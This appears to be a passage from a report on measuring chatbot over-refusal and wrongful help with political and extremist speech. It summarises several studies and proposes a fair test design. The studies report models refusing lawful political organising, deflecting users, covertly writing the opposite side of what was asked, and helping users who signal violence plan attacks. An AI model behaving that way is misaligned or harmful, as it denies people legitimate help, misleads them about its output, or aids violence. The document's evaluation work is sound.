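Unlike a limerick, a protest flyer also helps people act together, which matters to governments. Liu, Yu and colleagues call this quality collective-action potential in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. A statement criticising a policy has little of it, while a plan for a petition campaign against the policy has a lot. The idea comes from research on Chinese censorship, which found that the authorities often tolerated harsh criticism but removed posts that could bring people together.

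Liu and colleagues built 216 political requests, twelve for each of 18 topics. The twelve versions combine two levels of collective-action potential, two political directions (for or against the government) and three settings (China, a foreign democracy and an invented place). All the requests are lawful and nonviolent, and only the place names and the word for the government differ between settings.

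The requests went to four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and two small models that anyone can download. The table shows how often each group refused.

| Models | About China | About a democracy | About an invented place | Opinion only | Organising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 32.6% | 59.7% |
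| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 15.0% |
| Small, downloadable | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 5.6% | 48.6% |

Changing a request's setting to China raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by about 62 percentage points. In one example, Kimi gave a practical plan for a lawful petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese. The Chinese models treated invented places much like the foreign democracy, so the refusals were not caused simply by naming a place.

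The Chinese models refused 23.6% of requests for an opinion supporting the government and 41.7% of requests for one opposing it. They refused 53.7% of requests for help organising in support of the government and 65.7% of requests for help organising against it. On average, asking for help organising rather than an opinion raised the refusal rate by about 27 points, while opposing the government rather than supporting it raised the rate by about 15. Someone arranging a peaceful rally in support of the government was more likely to be refused than someone who only wanted to criticise it.

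The extra refusals seem to be a response to political organising rather than to organising in general. For non-political activities, organising raised refusals by only 8 points, though there were just twelve such requests.

American models showed a weaker form of the same pattern, almost entirely on requests about China. The published percentages imply that they refused about 45% of requests to organise something in China and almost none of the requests to organise elsewhere. They also seem to have been less even-handed about organising than about opinions. Based on the regression results, they refused roughly 22% of requests to organise against the government and 8% of requests to organise for it. This agrees with the Board's finding that American models are less helpful to protesters in a country where protest is dangerous.

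The Chinese models' refusals don't seem to come from an inability to tell criticism from organising. Liu and colleagues tested this by asking the four models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. Three completed the task, and they correctly recognised critical opinions as involving no mobilisation 95% of the time. As a group, the Chinese models had refused the same kind of request 42% of the time.

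### What a count of refusals misses

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the effect of organising hardly changed, at 29 points, but the gap between China and foreign countries shrank by about 42 points. This was partly because the models deflected the user, for instance towards official channels, in 23% of their Chinese answers and only 2% of their English ones. Counting deflections as failures to help widened the gap again, though it stayed smaller than in English. The labels for the Chinese answers are still provisional, but a tester who counted only outright refusals would have overestimated how helpful the models were.

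A model can also write the opposite of what the user asked for. Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University tested for this in a chapter for The Future of Free Speech (2025). They took 50 headlines from American and international news sites in June 2025 and had models turn them into 264 questions that people might disagree about, such as whether public broadcasting should keep its funding. They then asked four models to write a direct answer and a social media post on each side of every question, or 1,056 responses per model.

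None of the models refused any request. When Greene and Shapiro asked for a post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote one arguing "yes" 22% of the time. When asked for a "yes" post, GPT-4o argued "no" 11% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 13%. Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed 3% of the "no" posts and 2% of the "yes" posts, and Grok 4 reversed 6% and 2%. Direct answers were much more reliable, even from the two worst models, which suggests that the models treated publishing an argument differently from stating one.

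The Future of Free Speech's press release *AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (2025) attributes the 22% figure to "some models". The figure applies to two of the four models, and only to posts arguing "no".

GPT-4o labelled which side each text took, and a check against human coders found it right 89% of the time. Labelling errors probably don't explain most of the 22% reversal rate, because the same labeller found far fewer reversals in the posts from Gemini and Grok. The results for single topics rest on too little data to be reliable. For example, GPT-4o reversed four of the five posts arguing against free speech principles, but each request ran only once.

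Some of the reversals are easy to sympathise with. A model asked to argue that event organisers should not always put safety first wrote a post about how important safety is. Models asked for posts saying that people should be ashamed of being bisexual also argued the opposite. A model may have good reason to decline such a request, but it should say that it is declining. Otherwise, a user who asks for a post in a language she barely reads could publish the opposite of her own opinion.

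### A running score for contentious speech

These studies each tested models at one point in time, and models change every few months. SpeechMap, the volunteer project whose prompts ran into Microsoft's filter, tries to track the changes. It asks each new model to write the same contentious texts, and another model judges whether each reply is complete, evasive or a denial. A model's score is the percentage of its replies that are complete. SpeechMap now holds 569,000 responses from 269 models. About 64% of the responses are complete, 28% are denials and 7% are evasive.

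SpeechMap also ranks companies by their models' average score over six months, weighted toward recent releases. In the latest ranking, Mistral took first place from xAI, and Google came third. Anthropic was twentieth, with an average of 39.3. Among its Claude models, Opus 4.5 scored 50.7% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 29.0%.

Small technical choices can change these scores a lot. Grok 4.20 scored 98.2% when it reasoned before answering and 62.6% when it didn't. An earlier model, Grok 4 Fast, rose from about 78% to between 94% and 98% after xAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Each score therefore applies to a model with a particular set of instructions and settings, and a product built on the same model may behave differently.

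The choice of judge model also affects the scores. To cut costs, the project replaced GPT-4o with Grok 4.1 Fast and used it to relabel all the old responses. About 5% of the labels changed, mostly between "complete" and "evasive". The overall percentage of complete replies barely moved, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 5.9 points and one small Microsoft model gained 10.6. The new judge is made by xAI, one of the ranked companies. Nothing suggests that it favours xAI's models, and xAI lost first place, but outsiders would trust the ranking more if the judge came from a company that wasn't in it.

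Many of SpeechMap's prompts are deliberately offensive, so some of the denials may be the right reply, and the results should not be read as a measure of over-refusal alone. The project's developer says that the point is to follow trends and that 100% was never the goal. The evidence on trends is fairly encouraging. In its 2025 test of eight models, The Future of Free Speech found that refusals had fallen since its first test in 2024. The models from xAI, Meta and Mistral were the most open, and Alibaba's was the most restrictive.

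### Help for people who signal violence

The best-known test of wrongful help comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning organisation, and CNN. In November and December 2025, their researchers opened accounts posing as 13-year-old boys and tested ten chatbots in 18 scenarios, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They hinted at hatred or an interest in violence, then asked for things an attacker would need.

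Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* summarises the resulting report, *Killer Apps*. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than not, and only Claude regularly discouraged violence, in 76% of its responses. Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, encouraged violence in seven cases.

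The results are alarming, even allowing for the small number of scenarios. Gizmodo called the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour. They also concern practical planning rather than writing, so they are weak evidence of whether the same chatbots would polish an attack manifesto.

The test does measure whether a model connects a request with what the user said earlier, which matters for manifestos. Many of the questions would be harmless from somebody else, such as a new pupil who wants a map of the school. To see whether a chatbot responds to the warning signs, a tester would have to ask the same questions from an account that had given none. A chatbot that refuses both users is reacting to the subject, and one that helps both isn't using the earlier conversation.

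### Whether models argue for extremism

A model that won't help someone commit a crime may still try to talk people into committing it. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, tested this with 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories. These ranged from harmless opinions, such as which dessert is better, through political controversies and conspiracy theories to acts nearly everyone considers seriously wrong, including terrorism and other violence. The model under test had to persuade a sceptical user, played by a second model. A third model judged whether the tested model was trying to persuade in each message, and human annotators largely agreed with it.

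The harmless categories are useful in this design because a model that never tried to persuade anyone of anything would stand out immediately, and nobody would mistake it for a safe one.

In the original tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade on 35% of the seriously harmful topics. The most cautious of the leading models that Kowal and colleagues highlighted did so about a quarter of the time. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) then tested newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including ones about mass murder.

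Yet Gemini 3 Pro refused 96% of the violent requests in the Oversight Board's test only a month or so later. That test requested an argument or a limerick about violence against an authority, whereas the earlier one required the model to keep trying to persuade a particular reader. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of harmful attempts also ranged from about 25% to 90% depending on how much reasoning it did before answering, while the rates for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero. The rates for successive Gemini versions had gone up and down with no clear trend. Any one of these results alone would give the wrong idea of how safe the model was.

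Over-refusal and wrongful help don't always trade off against each other. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request for extreme persuasion, but it also refused 30% of the requests to criticise repressive governments.

A test of propaganda has to define the word carefully. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 to write persuasive articles in a propaganda style from 1,000 thesis statements, 553 of them from articles that a detection program had labelled as propaganda. That is a reasonable way to study rhetoric, but a company shouldn't count every such article as wrongful help. Repetition, exaggeration and a villain are normal in manifestos, and a tester who treated them as failures would reward a model for weakening the nurses' declaration.

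### Whether readers are persuaded

None of these tests shows that a model's extremist writing changes anybody's mind. Kowal and colleagues count attempts to persuade, partly because they think it would be unethical to try out arguments for terrorism on real people. Researchers who secretly tested AI persuasion on a Reddit debating forum faced severe criticism, even though they had left out extremism and incitement. Using a second model as the reader avoids the ethical problem, but researchers dispute whether a model reacts as a person would.

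Evidence from other subjects makes some effect plausible. Kowal and colleagues cite studies in which conversations with models weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, made them more willing to get vaccinated, or increased their concern about the climate. They also cite research that finds models about as persuasive as people. But persuading someone to kill is very different from persuading them to get vaccinated, and a manifesto's reader can't reply as the people in those conversations could.

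Google's own tests don't settle the question either. Kowal and colleagues report that the odds of changing a participant's belief were on average about twice as high for Gemini 3 Pro as for Gemini 2.5. But the tests had so few participants, and such wide margins of error, that the difference could have been due to chance. Google concluded that it had no evidence of greater persuasive power, while Kowal and colleagues think an increase is more likely, and the data are compatible with both positions.

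This uncertainty gives a company little reason to relax, because a text that moves one reader in a hundred thousand could still do terrible harm if it spreads. But it is a reason to doubt any estimate of the number of people radicalised that is based on a rate of attempts.

### Why one good score proves little

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score in a test like *Killer Apps*, while one that agreed to everything would come first on SpeechMap. The rankings of real models also depend heavily on which error the tester was looking for.

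Claude is the clearest example of a model whose ranking depends on the test. It did best in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL, 2026) also ranked it first of six models for detecting and countering antisemitic and extremist content, after more than 25,000 chats. Claude scored 80, and Grok came last (Swindle, *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism*). The order is almost reversed on SpeechMap, where Claude's developer, Anthropic, ranks twentieth and Grok's, xAI, ranks second.

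These results are compatible, since recognising hatred and writing contentious texts on request are different skills, and a model could do both well. But somebody choosing a model for a newspaper or a trade union would reach opposite conclusions from the two lists, and neither list shows how the model treats an angry but peaceful declaration compared with a call for murder.

Some tests measure both errors. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page describes results for 26 models on two sets of prompts, one sensitive but harmless and one toxic. The released sample has 150 prompts per model in each set. A model does well only if it answers the first set and refuses the second. The scoring is weak because a program looks for typical refusal phrases and counts everything else as an answer. It would count a post that argued the wrong side, or a declaration that left out its accusations, as help.

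### Building a fair test

The best way to test models on manifestos is to compare pairs of requests that differ in one feature. The testers should decide the right reply to each request beforehand. They need people with different politics for this, because someone who dislikes a cause will find its manifestos more dangerous. Where they can't agree, as may happen with the farmers' blockade, they should report the results separately and count neither reply as an error.

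Some changes should leave the reply alone and others should alter it. A test needs both kinds. These examples start from the nurses' declaration and other requests discussed earlier:

| What changes | What the model should do |
| --- | --- |
| The nurses want the hospital closed, not saved | Write an equally forceful text |
| The hospital is in Thailand, not Chile | Write it, perhaps with a legal warning |
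| The request is in Thai, not English | Write an equally good text |
| The draft is furious, not calm | Keep the anger |
| Readers are to organise a petition, not just agree | Write it |
| Readers are to beat up the director, not march | Decline that call |
| The villain's speech is to be a real leaflet, not a scene | Decline the leaflet |
| People will find the page "afterwards", not hear it at a meeting | Ask about the user's safety |

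The first five rows can reveal over-refusal, and the last three can reveal wrongful help. To pass the first five, the model has to write both texts. Treating the two requests alike is not enough, because the model could do that by refusing both.

The two requests in a pair should have the same length, tone and amount of detail. This is difficult because replacing a landlord with a minister changes both the target's power and the country's politics, and a translator can easily make a slogan more violent. A native speaker should therefore check every translation. Adding an invented place, as Liu and colleagues did, helps show whether a difference comes from a particular country or from naming any country.

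#### How many requests

Because replies vary by chance, testers should run each request at least about five times. They should also vary the wording across requests, because a word that happens to trigger refusals can affect every run of the request that contains it. A test with 100 differently worded requests run five times each is much more informative than one with five requests run 100 times each.

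The testers can compare two causes by looking only at the pairs where the outcomes differ. Suppose they send 200 pairs of requests about blockades, with one request in each pair about a blockade by farmers and the other about one by climate activists, and take the most common outcome of each request's five runs. The model helps with both or refuses both in 185 pairs, refuses only the activists in 12, and refuses only the farmers in 3. If the model were even-handed, each of those 15 differing pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3, in either direction, would be about 3.5%. That split is decent evidence of bias, but a split of 9 to 6 would not be.

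Testing for wrongful help takes more requests than testing for over-refusal, because even rare failures matter. If a model declines all 60 dangerous requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be almost 5%, since a model that failed 5% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of declining all 60 (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 requests. A company can't write that many different requests by hand, but it can have a model draft variations and ask people to discard the unrealistic ones.

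#### Who labels the replies

A model can do most of the labelling, as long as people check a random sample without knowing which model wrote each response. The Oversight Board did this by having two people label each of 390 responses, and its program was right 97% of the time. Liu and colleagues had two people check 480 responses.

Even a labelling program that is 97% accurate isn't accurate enough to measure rare errors. Suppose a model gives wrongful help to 1% of dangerous requests, and the program mislabels 3% of the wrongful replies and 3% of the acceptable ones. The measured rate of wrongful help would be about 3.9% (0.01 × 0.97 + 0.99 × 0.03), and about three-quarters of the replies labelled as wrongful help would actually be acceptable. So a person should read every reply the program labels as wrongful help and a sample of the rest.

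The labels should distinguish between replies that are complete, openly partial, secretly diluted, reversed, evasive or refusals. Dilution is the hardest to judge. A reader can check whether the draft still has the grievance, the "we", the opponent and the demand that the user asked for in the manifesto. The reader can then say which draft in a pair is more forceful, without knowing which cause came first.

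#### What to report

The testers should publish both error rates for the same model with the same settings. Here are four invented models, each tested on the same peaceful and dangerous requests:

| Model | Peaceful requests refused, diluted or reversed | Dangerous requests met |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% |
| Agrees to everything | 0% | 100% |
| A | 4% | 2% |
| B | 1% | 6% |

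Most users would prefer B, but a company that worried mainly about the rare dangerous user would prefer A. The right choice depends on how many such users there are and how much the model's text would help them. Readers can't make that choice from the table alone, but they can see the tradeoff, which a single average would hide.

Each rate should also be broken down by cause and language. If most of the test is in English, a model could refuse 30% of peaceful requests in Thai and still have an overall refusal rate of 4% for peaceful requests.

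Testers should say whether they used the public chatbot or a developer interface, which filters were on, and how much reasoning the model did. They should keep some requests secret so that a company can't train its model to pass. They should also repeat the test whenever the model or its standing instructions change. xAI raised Grok 4 Fast's score by up to 20 points by editing only those instructions, and a later edit could lower it again even if xAI doesn't announce a new model.
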